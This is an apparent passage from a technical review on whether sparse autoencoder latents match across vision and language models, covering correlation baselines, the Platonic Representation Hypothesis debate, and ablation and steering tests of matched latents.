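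Another option is to calculate how the output depends on the activations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) estimated which direction at a given layer would most increase a model's tendency to produce each word, then compared the arrangement of these directions in 23 language models. In late layers, the similarity between models from different families averaged 0.78, on a scale where unrelated arrangements score about 0. The calculation uses the model's later layers, so it reflects information that the activations alone lack. But it only predicts the effect of small changes, so Murphy and Brostow also tested it by intervening.

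### Two independent detectors with a correlation of 0.73

Latents 301 and 7,212 have a correlation of 0.75, barely more than the 0.73 expected from two good face detectors with unrelated errors. To derive the 0.73, suppose that a latent in A and a latent in B each fire on 90% of face images and 1% of others, always at the same strength. Suppose also that they are independent within each category, so B's latent is no more likely to miss a face that A's latent missed than any other face.

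With h for the hit rate (0.9), f for the false-alarm rate (0.01) and p for the share of images that show faces (0.05), the correlation follows in five steps:

share of images on which each latent fires: q = ph + (1 − p)f = 0.0545

share on which both fire: ph² + (1 − p)f² = 0.0406

covariance = 0.0406 − q² = 0.0376

variance of each latent = q(1 − q) = 0.0515

correlation = 0.0376 / 0.0515 = 0.73

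Among face images, both latents fire on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of images, so their covariance is 0.81 − 0.9² = 0 and their correlation is zero. The whole correlation of 0.73 comes from the difference in firing rates between face images and other images.

The covariance over all images simplifies to p(1 − p)(h − f)², so it depends on p, the share of test images that show faces. The correlation between the same two latents would be 0.80 if half the images showed faces and 0.07 if one in a thousand did.

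The simplest test is therefore to correlate the latents across the face images only. Latents 301 and 7,212 each fire on 450 of the 500 faces, so if they were independent, both would fire on about 405. Suppose both actually fire on 415 faces and on 5 of the other images. Their correlation among faces is then 0.22, which is clearly above zero for 500 images but far below 0.75.

The overall correlation changes little with how many faces the two latents share. If they fired on exactly the same 450 faces and agreed only by chance on other images, the correlation would be 0.81. If they shared only 400 faces, the fewest possible, it would be 0.72.

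To use all the images at once, the researcher can subtract from each activation the latent's average for that image's category, then correlate the remainders. For latents 301 and 7,212 this gives only 0.10, because about two thirds of the remaining variance comes from images without faces, where their activations are barely correlated. She should also subtract separate averages for dogs, cars and any other labelled categories. Otherwise, if both latents sometimes fire on dogs, their shared response to the category will look like a shared response to individual images.

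She can also change the baseline by shuffling B's images within categories, faces only with faces and other images only with other images. A full shuffle brings the correlation close to zero, which any pair of face detectors would easily beat. The within-category shuffle leaves it at about 0.73, only about 0.03 below the real pair's correlation. Bangachev and colleagues used the full shuffle when they matched whole dictionaries across models, and the real correlation was thousands of standard deviations above the shuffled average. This rules out independence, but dictionaries that agreed only on broad categories would probably pass the same test.

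Two latents can both be good face detectors even if their activations have zero correlation among faces. In that case they agree on the category but on nothing finer, perhaps because their errors are noise. If both fire on nearly every face, researchers should correlate the strengths of their activations, since whether they fire hardly varies, and compare the result with a seed ceiling measured across the same faces.

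Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, applied a within-category test to monkeys and image classifiers. They used recordings from neurons in the visual cortex of two monkeys viewing 3,200 images from eight categories, including faces, cars and fruits. For each pair of categories, they found the direction in each monkey's or model's activity that best separates the two categories. They then measured how far along this direction each image falls and correlated these positions between monkeys or models, separately for each category.

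A classifier could use the monkeys' neural activity to distinguish the categories with over 90% accuracy, but the correlation between the two monkeys was only 0.57. Between the monkeys and 43 image classifiers, the correlation averaged 0.29, and classifiers that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to agree with the monkeys less. These correlations are corrected for noise. The results show that two systems can separate the same categories and still disagree about which images are clear examples. They don't show how well SAE latents would align, because Qian and colleagues used labels to find the directions.

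### Other sources of agreement

If A and B trained on the same web photographs, latents 301 and 7,212 may match because both models learned the same patterns in how people take photographs, such as putting faces in the centre. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small networks on datasets with controlled amounts of overlap. In another experiment, they trained both networks on the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits but with different labels, so that, for example, one learned to name the shapes and the other the digits. Similarity tended to rise with shared data and with shared tasks, and was highest when the networks shared both.

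Shared training data weakens the claim that two models would have learned to detect faces independently, though not the claim that both detect them. A control for this would compare encoders trained on separately collected data. Splitting one collection in half would not be enough, because photographers' habits would be the same in both halves.

Architecture and the test images can also produce agreement without learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more similar to one another than trained ones were (0.864 versus 0.612). *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) traces some high scores between random networks to similarities among the inputs, and proposes a correction. For single latents, the researcher could use regression to remove the effects of brightness, contrast and similar properties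 from both sets of activations before correlating them. She should also run the comparison on copies of A and B with random weights.

A narrow test set can hide differences between latents. If all 500 faces look straight at the camera, the images can't show that latent 301 also fires on profiles and latent 7,212 doesn't. Li and colleagues tested their networks on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets, because agreement on one dataset doesn't always carry over to another.

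Choosing the category in advance also guarantees some agreement, because any two good face detectors will correlate. The researcher could instead match latents across the dictionaries without using labels, then check whether the face latents were matched to each other.

Differences in background can make two latents correlate even when every picture is of a face. Suppose half of the 500 faces have blurred backgrounds, and each latent fires on all of the blurred pictures but only 80% of the sharp ones. If the latents are otherwise independent, both will fire on 410 of the faces, and their correlation among faces will be 0.11. Blur would then explain half of the 0.22 correlation between latents 301 and 7,212. To check this, the researcher can calculate the correlation separately for blurred and sharp pictures, or edit the photographs to swap the backgrounds. Editing a photograph shows what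 makes a latent fire, but not how the latent affects the model's output.

Reporting only the best pairs also inflates agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines this problem in studies that compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 24 layers each give 576 comparisons, so the best score is partly luck, as it is in a search over thousands of latents. The paper's control repeats the whole search after each shuffle and keeps the highest score each time. It sets a real score to zero unless that score exceeds a high percentile of these maxima, and rescales scores above the threshold so that a perfect match is still 1.

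The same control works for a search over latents, but it can't correct for results that a researcher leaves out. If she tests 50 categories and reports only the three with the highest correlations, readers can't tell whether the other 47 had matches. She should choose the categories beforehand and report the results for all of them. If the latents come from a shared dictionary, she should also use solo selection, because joint selection can raise the correlation by itself.

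### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Models may agree because they are all learning about the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It suggests three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks favour simple solutions.

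Huh and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from neighbour overlap, the share of an item's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks were more alike. They also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Better language models overlapped more with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

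They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world made up of separate events. Some models learn by predicting which observations occur close together in time. Under certain conditions, the best such model gives two observations a and b a similarity equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If each event corresponds to exactly one picture and one sentence, two pictures occur together as often as the matching sentences do. A model trained on the pictures and one trained on the sentences would then learn the same similarities.

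Real pictures and sentences don't correspond in this way. Many pictures fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and Huh and colleagues themselves ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Bangachev and colleagues also object that real models have to fit the similarities among billions of items into vectors of a few thousand numbers. They know of no evidence that the PMI values allow this.

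If the hypothesis were exactly true of A and B, their SAEs could match perfectly. Two sets of vectors with identical inner products differ only by a rotation (or reflection), which doesn't change how well an SAE can reconstruct them. Any dictionary that worked for A would therefore work equally well for B after rotation, and any disagreement between the SAEs would come from their training. But a match between two face latents is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because models that shared only broad categories could produce it too.

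Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that broad categories are most of what vision and language models share. With only 1,024 items to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbours because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. They found that the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLlama, a language model, was 0.135 with 1,024 items and 0.008 with 15 million.

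Matching ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million items is a much stricter test than matching ten out of 1,024, so some decline in overlap is unsurprising. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed stable. But under the strict test, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections. This suggests that the low score between vision and language models reflects a real difference in how they arrange similar items.

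They also compared the models on ImageNet photographs with detailed captions, by checking whether the models rank the distances between images in the same order. Agreement between vision and language models was 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models over all images, and 77% to 85% within single classes. For class averages, agreement was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 between the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to agreement between vision models, agreement within classes was nearly as high as agreement on class averages, so the results don't divide neatly into agreement on categories and disagreement within them.

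Gröger and colleagues propose the narrower hypothesis that models converge on which items are near one another but not on the distances between them. After they corrected for model size and searching over layers, neighbour overlap between vision and language models remained, but the trend towards convergence in measures of overall structure largely disappeared. Koepke and colleagues reply that comparing each item's ten nearest neighbours among about 1,000 items still measures only broad similarity.

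Another dispute is whether language models still become more like vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues found that the earlier trend doesn't continue in recent models when improvement is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. Across 21 language models, scores on a test of general knowledge correlated at 0.46 with neighbour overlap for Wikipedia captions and at 0.66 for careful descriptions of photographs. The second correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. However, they also used ten neighbours out of 1,024, so their results don't answer the objection about fine detail.

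Size may not be the main cause of convergence either. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text model with 109 million parameters aligned better with vision models than a language model with 72 billion did (0.184 against 0.154). The smaller model had trained on text that accompanied web images, which again suggests that training data and method matter.

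Most of this debate is about how vision models compare with language models. A and B are both image encoders, so the researcher can expect more agreement between them than between a vision model and a language model. She still has to test whether latents 301 and 7,212 have more in common than the category they respond to.

### Where descriptive evidence is enough

Descriptive evidence is the practical way to find candidates for intervention. Recording A's activations on 10,000 images takes 10,000 runs of the model. Removing each of its 16,384 latents in turn on every image would take about 164 million runs of the later layers. Matching and within-category tests can narrow the candidates to a few pairs worth intervening on.

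Some questions are only about what the models encode. A museum choosing between encoders A and B to sort its photographs might want to know which one separates oboes from clarinets, and it can test this on held-out images. The biologist who worked with Beattie and colleagues to examine latents for butterfly wings could recognize useful traits without knowing whether DINOv3 relies on them.

Descriptive evidence can also justify reusing a label. If a researcher has carefully described latent 301, she can apply the description to latent 7,212 in model B once she has shown that both respond to the same kinds of input, including kinds she didn't use for matching. The label describes what activates the latent, so it remains correct even if model B's later layers don't use the latent. If latent 301 fires on drawings of faces while latent 7,212 fires only on photographs, she can reject the shared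 label without intervening on either model.

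## Testing matched features by intervention

Researchers who studied image classifiers found years ago that a selective unit isn't necessarily an important one. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues compared each unit's average activation on its preferred class, m_best, with its average on all other classes, m_rest:

class selectivity = (m_best − m_rest) / (m_best + m_rest)

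They then removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's accuracy fell. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of that drop. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos instead rewarded or penalized selectivity during training. In one network that classified small photographs, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

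Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied to Morcos and colleagues in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how removing it affects overall accuracy. But they found that removing one unit could greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes, and that selectivity was a good predictor of a unit's importance to individual classes. Overall accuracy hides these losses. If removing latent 301 caused encoder A to misclassify another 20% of faces, accuracy over all 10,000 test images would fall by only one percentage point, because 5% of them show faces. Leavitt and Morcos's result still stands. It shows that a network can do without highly selective units, but a network that has them may still use them.

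### Designing the test

To compare the roles of latents 301 and 7,212, the researcher needs tasks that both encoders can do. She could train one classifier on each encoder's output to recognize 50 people and another to recognize common objects, then leave the classifiers unchanged while she intervenes. The two interventions are:

ablation: x_new = x − zd

steering: x_new = x + αsd

Here x is the activation vector, z is the latent's activation on that input, and d is the latent's unit direction. In the second line, s is a typical strong activation of the latent and α is the dose.

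Subtracting zd from the original activation keeps the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Some researchers instead replace x with a reconstruction that leaves out the latent, which mixes the effect of removing the latent with the effect of reconstruction error. Suppose accuracy is 80% normally, 78% with the full reconstruction and 77% with the reconstruction minus latent 301. Of the three-percentage-point drop, two points come from reconstruction error and one from removing the latent.

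Steering, unlike ablation, requires choosing a strength, which has to be scaled to each model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that the activation vectors in the layers they steered had an average length of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding 35 units along a latent's direction would therefore be a change of about 2% of the average length in Qwen3 but about 100% in Llama. Ognev and colleagues account for this by setting the scale s in each model to the median of the latent's 20 strongest activations.

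The researcher also needs controls, because removing any latent does some damage. For each face latent she should remove many others from the same SAE that have nothing to do with faces but fire about as often and as strongly. These invented results show the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| What she removes | Recognizing people | Recognizing objects |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 301 in A | −9 | −1 |
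| Average control in A | −1 | −1 |
| Latent 7,212 in B | −2 | −1 |
| Average control in B | −2 | −1 |

Model A uses latent 301 to recognize people, while removing latent 7,212 from model B hurts performance no more than removing an ordinary latent. The activations of the two latents could still have a correlation of 0.75. If removing latent 7,212 had lowered B's scores on both tasks by nine points, that would show that B relies on it, but would not be evidence that it has a special role in recognizing people.

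### Latents for a single word

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran this kind of test on a very narrow category, a single token in a language model's vocabulary. They looked for latents whose direction points towards the model's input vector for a particular token. They then removed each latent wherever it fired in 4,096 passages and measured the change in the token's logit, the score from which the model calculates the token's probability. As controls, they used other latents from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two of the tested latent's.

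Cho and colleagues tested all 208 layers in seven combinations of model and SAE family. In 178 of them, removing single-token latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing controls did. The controls were similar in strength but not necessarily in frequency, which matters less here than it would for the face latents because they averaged the effect only over positions where a latent was active. A latent that points towards a token might also affect its logit for purely geometric reasons, so they ran a further comparison with latents that pointed towards a token about as closely. The effect remained significant in eight of nine cases.

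Many of these effects were small. For content nouns, the largest group, removal lowered the logit by 0.063 on average. If the other logits stayed the same, this would lower the token's odds by about 6%. For numbers, the average drop was 0.52, which would lower the odds by about 41%.

The size of the effect also depended on the SAE. On Gemma 3 1B, removal had a significant effect in 18 of 25 layers with BatchTopK SAEs, but in only 9 of 26 with SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope collection. Cho and colleagues compared 627 pairs of latents that represented the same token in the same model, one from each type of SAE. Removing the BatchTopK latent usually disturbed later layers more. So if ablating latents 301 and 7,212 has different effects, the cause may be a difference between the SAEs rather than between encoders A and B.

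Some latents appeared to be redundant. After each ablation, Cho and colleagues measured the token's rank directly from the activations at the same layer. The rank stayed within twice its original value for 96% to 98% of latents in SAEs from the Llama Scope collection, compared with 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope on two Gemma 2 models and 91% on Gemma 3 1B. They suspect the gap comes from differences in how the SAEs were trained, but the two collections also cover different language models, which may explain part of it.

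The effect of removing a latent also depends on its layer. Removing one in a late layer changed the output 13 to 30 times as much as removing one in an early layer, while early removals disrupted the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much as late removals did. A researcher who compares an early latent in one model with a late latent in another could mistake this effect of depth for a difference in the latents' roles.

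A clear description doesn't guarantee a useful intervention. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2025) ranks 90 SAEs from three language models, once by how interpretable their latents are and once by how well they work for steering. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of about 0.30. If there are no ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

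### Redundancy and excessive strength

If a network has two ways of doing something, removing either one may have little effect. Suppose encoder A has a second latent, for eyes and mouths, that works nearly as well as latent 301 for recognizing people. Removing either latent alone might lower accuracy by one percentage point, while removing both might lower it by 15. The researcher should therefore also remove groups of related latents, and compare the effect with that of removing control groups of the same size.

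Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for this pattern in Qwen3-1.7B with three latents labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. They subtracted a fixed amount of each latent's direction at every token. Unlike ablation, this changes the activation even where the latent is off. Suppressing one latent by 500 units left answers to practical requests, such as one for a tomato soup recipe, intact. Suppressing all three by 500 units each sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe but with codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of the content.

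A detector for such codes flagged 7 of 72 answers when the original three latents were suppressed. It flagged only 6 of 2,400 when the activations were pushed equally far in random directions, and none of 360 for five other sets of three latents with the same combined strength. So the codes depended on which latents were suppressed. The evidence for redundancy is weaker, because suppressing three latents changes the activation almost twice as much as suppressing one by the same amount. When a single latent was suppressed twice as strongly, 1 of 90 answers had the codes. That is still a lower rate than 7 of 72, but the comparison depends on only eight answers with codes. Suppressing the other sets of three latents also made between 8% and 54% of answers break down in more ordinary ways, such as endless repetition, compared with 4% for the original set.

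Strong doses can also give contradictory impressions of what a latent does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked Qwen3 questions such as "Are you sentient?" and steered the latent labelled as AI disclaimers:

| Units added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

The latent would seem to produce disclaimers if tested only at a steering strength of −1,000, and to prevent them if tested only at 1,000. At 500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with talk of deep contemplation. But only 12 of 96 answers at that strength were free of repeated phrases and had a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual automatic checks, which look for repeated words and very short answers, flagged none of the other 84.

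A similar latent in Gemma 2 2B gave cleaner results. Subtracting 200 units lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61% and raised the share written as "we" from 6% to 100%. The text was nearly as varied as before. A label based on the inputs that activate the latent had therefore missed part of its direction's effect on the output. To compare steering in two models, researchers should test several steering strengths in both directions and check output quality at each.

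### Ablations in retrained autoencoders

Effects have a seed ceiling, as correlations do. It is how similar the effects of matched latents are when the SAEs come from the same model. Li (2026) measured it in DINOv2 and SigLIP in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li trained five SAEs from different random starts in each of three settings and sampled 128 latents from each SAE. The Hungarian algorithm matched each sampled latent by direction to one latent in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

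Li then removed each latent and, separately, its partner, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output on 500 new photographs. With δ_1 for the change from removing the latent and δ_2 for the change from removing its partner, the error is:

output error = (sum of ‖δ_2 − δ_1‖²) / (sum of ‖δ_1‖²)

A pair passed if this error was at most 0.25. A partner whose removal has the same effect at half the strength would barely pass.

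| Encoder and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed | Passed among pairs with similar directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 89% |

The last column covers pairs whose encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine above 0.7. No pairs outside this group passed the test. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting whose partner came from an SAE with random decoder directions passed either, and neither did any pairs that Li made by shuffling the partners. The test is strict, so a pair that failed may still have had broadly similar effects.

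Feature splitting explains few of the failures. Li tried replacing the partner with up to eight latents, and then with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. In the setting with the most passes, the first change raised the number of passes from 1,790 to 1,795, and the second raised it to 1,852.

Li could predict nearly all the results without running the later layers, by comparing what the two latents contribute at the layer where the SAEs were trained:

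layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across all image tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Predicting a pass whenever this error was at most 0.25 was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs. Li added this rule after seeing the first results, but it was wrong for fewer than 2% of pairs on new photographs and on a new sample of latents.

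A fairly good match can still fail this rule. Suppose the researcher retrains A's SAE and finds a latent with the same direction and overall strength as latent 301, but the cosine between their activations is 0.80. The layer error is then 2 − 2 × 0.80 = 0.4. The match would pass only if the cosine were at least 0.875. The median correlation between matched latents of Qwen3's two SAEs was 0.77, and for latents that rarely fire, the correlation and the cosine are almost the same.

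Within one encoder, a very close match in activations and directions is good evidence of a similar effect, because the same later layers receive almost the same change. One exception was a pair in DINOv2 with a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on a third set of photographs. This reasoning doesn't apply between encoders A and B, because their later layers differ. The researcher also can't assume that Li's pass rates apply to faces. Li couldn't tell whether the latents that passed kept the same name in the other SAE, because too few of them could be named with object labels.

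### Effects of shared latents in four language models

SharedSAE gives the most direct evidence about the same latents in different models. Ognev and colleagues scored the descriptions of 100 latents in each of the four models, then correlated the latents' scores between models. Where two values appear, they come from two ways of writing the descriptions.

| Score | What it measures | Correlation between models |
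|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether the description is specific and unambiguous | 0.91–0.93 |
| Faithfulness | Whether intervening on the latent produces the described behaviour | 0.37–0.46 |
| Input score | How far the latent reflects patterns in the input | 0.52 |
| Output score | How far the latent influences the output | 0.48 |

The low correlation for faithfulness suggests that models use shared latents differently, but it may also reflect noisy measurement. If repeating the faithfulness test on one model gave scores that correlated at only 0.5 with the first set, scores from two models with identical effects would also correlate at about 0.5. The input and output scores correlate about equally well across models, so they don't show that models agree less on what a latent does than on what activates it. These correlations also compare scores rather than effects, so a latent could steer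 one model towards religion and another towards geology and still have the same output score in both.

Ognev and colleagues therefore compared the effects of 280 latents directly. In each model, they added each latent at four times its typical strong activation and listed the 30 tokens whose logits rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19 for matched latents and 0.00 for mismatched ones. The overlap understates the agreement because the same concept can appear in different words or languages. One latent for layers of rock promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese words with related meanings in Qwen3. Other latents, which responded to word fragments, promoted incoherent sets of tokens in every model.

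They also steered 12 of the shared latents while the models continued 16 fixed prompts. Language models judged whether the concept was present and rated coherence from 1 to 5, without being told which texts were steered. At a dose of one typical strong activation, the share of texts with the concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, and coherence hardly changed. At twice that dose, the share rose by 30 to 42 points, but coherence fell from about 4 to about 2.5. These coherence figures exclude Gemma, whose texts scored below 2 even without steering. Steering random latents at the same strength changed the share by at most 4 points.

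Latents for broad topics or styles worked best for steering. At the double dose, latents for geology and for text in capital letters worked in all four models, and latents for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Latents that detect particular kinds of token, such as month names or the years in citations, never made any model produce those tokens. A detector can therefore match almost perfectly across models and still be useless for steering, perhaps because the models use it to process input and not to generate output.

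The steering results are good evidence that some shared latents have similar effects in different models. SharedSAE's training rewarded matching activations but not matching effects, so it didn't directly build in this agreement. However, it did put the latents in correspondence, and the steering test used only 12 already-labeled latents. Pairs of latents from separately trained SAEs match less closely, and their effects might too. Steering also shows what a model does when a latent is unusually active, which may differ from how the model normally uses it. The benchmark InterVenchA includes a complementary test, which finds the latents that matter for a task in one model and removes them in another.

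### Emotions in seven language models

In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) studied six categories closer to the examples of faces and moral violations. They collected 9,870 texts whose writers had reported feeling anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise or disgust, and had seven language models, six of them from the Gemma family, name the emotion. For each emotion, they chose active latents whose removal changed that emotion's logit much more than the other emotions' logits. This left an average of 251 latents per model.

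Removing all of an emotion's latents in one layer often changed the model's answer. In Gemma 2 9B, it changed fewer than 20% of the correct answers in the earliest layers tested and around 80% in the last ones. Some of this is expected, because Shu and colleagues had selected the latents for their effect on the logits. The differences between emotions are more informative. Averaged over the models, removal changed the most answers for fear and the fewest for disgust. Shu and colleagues also copied the activations of an emotion's latents from one text into another. Activations copied from fearful texts were the most likely to change the answer to the matching emotion, while those for disgust often changed it to anger.

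Amplifying the latents showed why researchers have to measure off-target effects. Amplifying the disgust latents raised the models' average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for disgust from about 0.4 to 0.6 and hardly affected most other emotions. Amplifying the surprise latents made recognition worse for nearly every emotion. These latents are often weakly active on texts about other emotions, so amplifying them made the models answer "surprise" too often. Researchers who counted only the surprised texts that the models now recognized could have mistaken this for a success.

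The results suggest that these models organize emotions in similar ways, with disgust close to anger. But Shu and colleagues chose the latents separately in each model and did not report matching individual latents across models. They could pair disgust latents across models by their activations, then test whether a latent that also promotes anger in one model has a partner that does the same in another. The test would ideally include more models from outside the Gemma family, since related models may share traits that others lack.

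### Similar answers from different latents

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) report in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* that even one model can reach similar answers in different ways. They sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. For each answer, they calculated one vector representing its meaning and another representing how much each latent contributed to it. The latents came from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a model component's output from that component's input.

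Answers grouped together by meaning often differed in which latents had contributed to them, and answers grouped by contributions had mixed meanings. Part of this mismatch may come from wording, because the contributions are calculated for the particular tokens in each answer, and two answers can express the same thing in different words. The contributions are also estimates, calculated by multiplying each latent's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, so they may be inaccurate for large changes such as removing a latent.

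The study compares answers within a single model, so it does not directly test whether latents match between models. It suggests that the effect of removing a latent can depend on which questions the researcher asks. If latent 301 helps encoder A recognize people in portraits but not in crowds, and latent 7,212 helps encoder B recognize them in crowds but not in portraits, a test set containing only portraits would make it look as though only A uses its face latent.

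### What a failed ablation doesn't prove

If removing latent 7,212 affects recognition of people no more than removing a control does, the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Suppose the ablation changes whether B's answer is correct on 10% of 500 face images, with about as many answers becoming correct as incorrect. The 95% margin of error is then about 2.8 percentage points, so the researcher could rule out an effect of nine points, like that of latent 301 in A, but not one of two points. The margin would be wider for a rare category such as oboes, with fewer test images.

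Even a precise result of zero would have several possible explanations. Another latent may serve the same function, or B may rely on information about faces that its SAE failed to reconstruct. B might also use latent 7,212 for something the researcher didn't test, such as judging age or locating people in a picture. She could check for such uses by testing more tasks and measuring all changes in B's output, not just those that affect the classifier for people.

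A failed ablation would not show that models A and B process faces differently. A researcher could remove B's five best face latents together and compare the effect with that of removing groups of five control latents. If accuracy on people falls by nine points when the face latents are removed, B uses information about whether faces are present but spreads it over several latents. If accuracy doesn't fall, she could train a simple classifier to detect faces from B's activations and remove the direction it uses. This test doesn't depend on the SAE, so a drop in accuracy would show that the SAE's latents had missed something B relies on.
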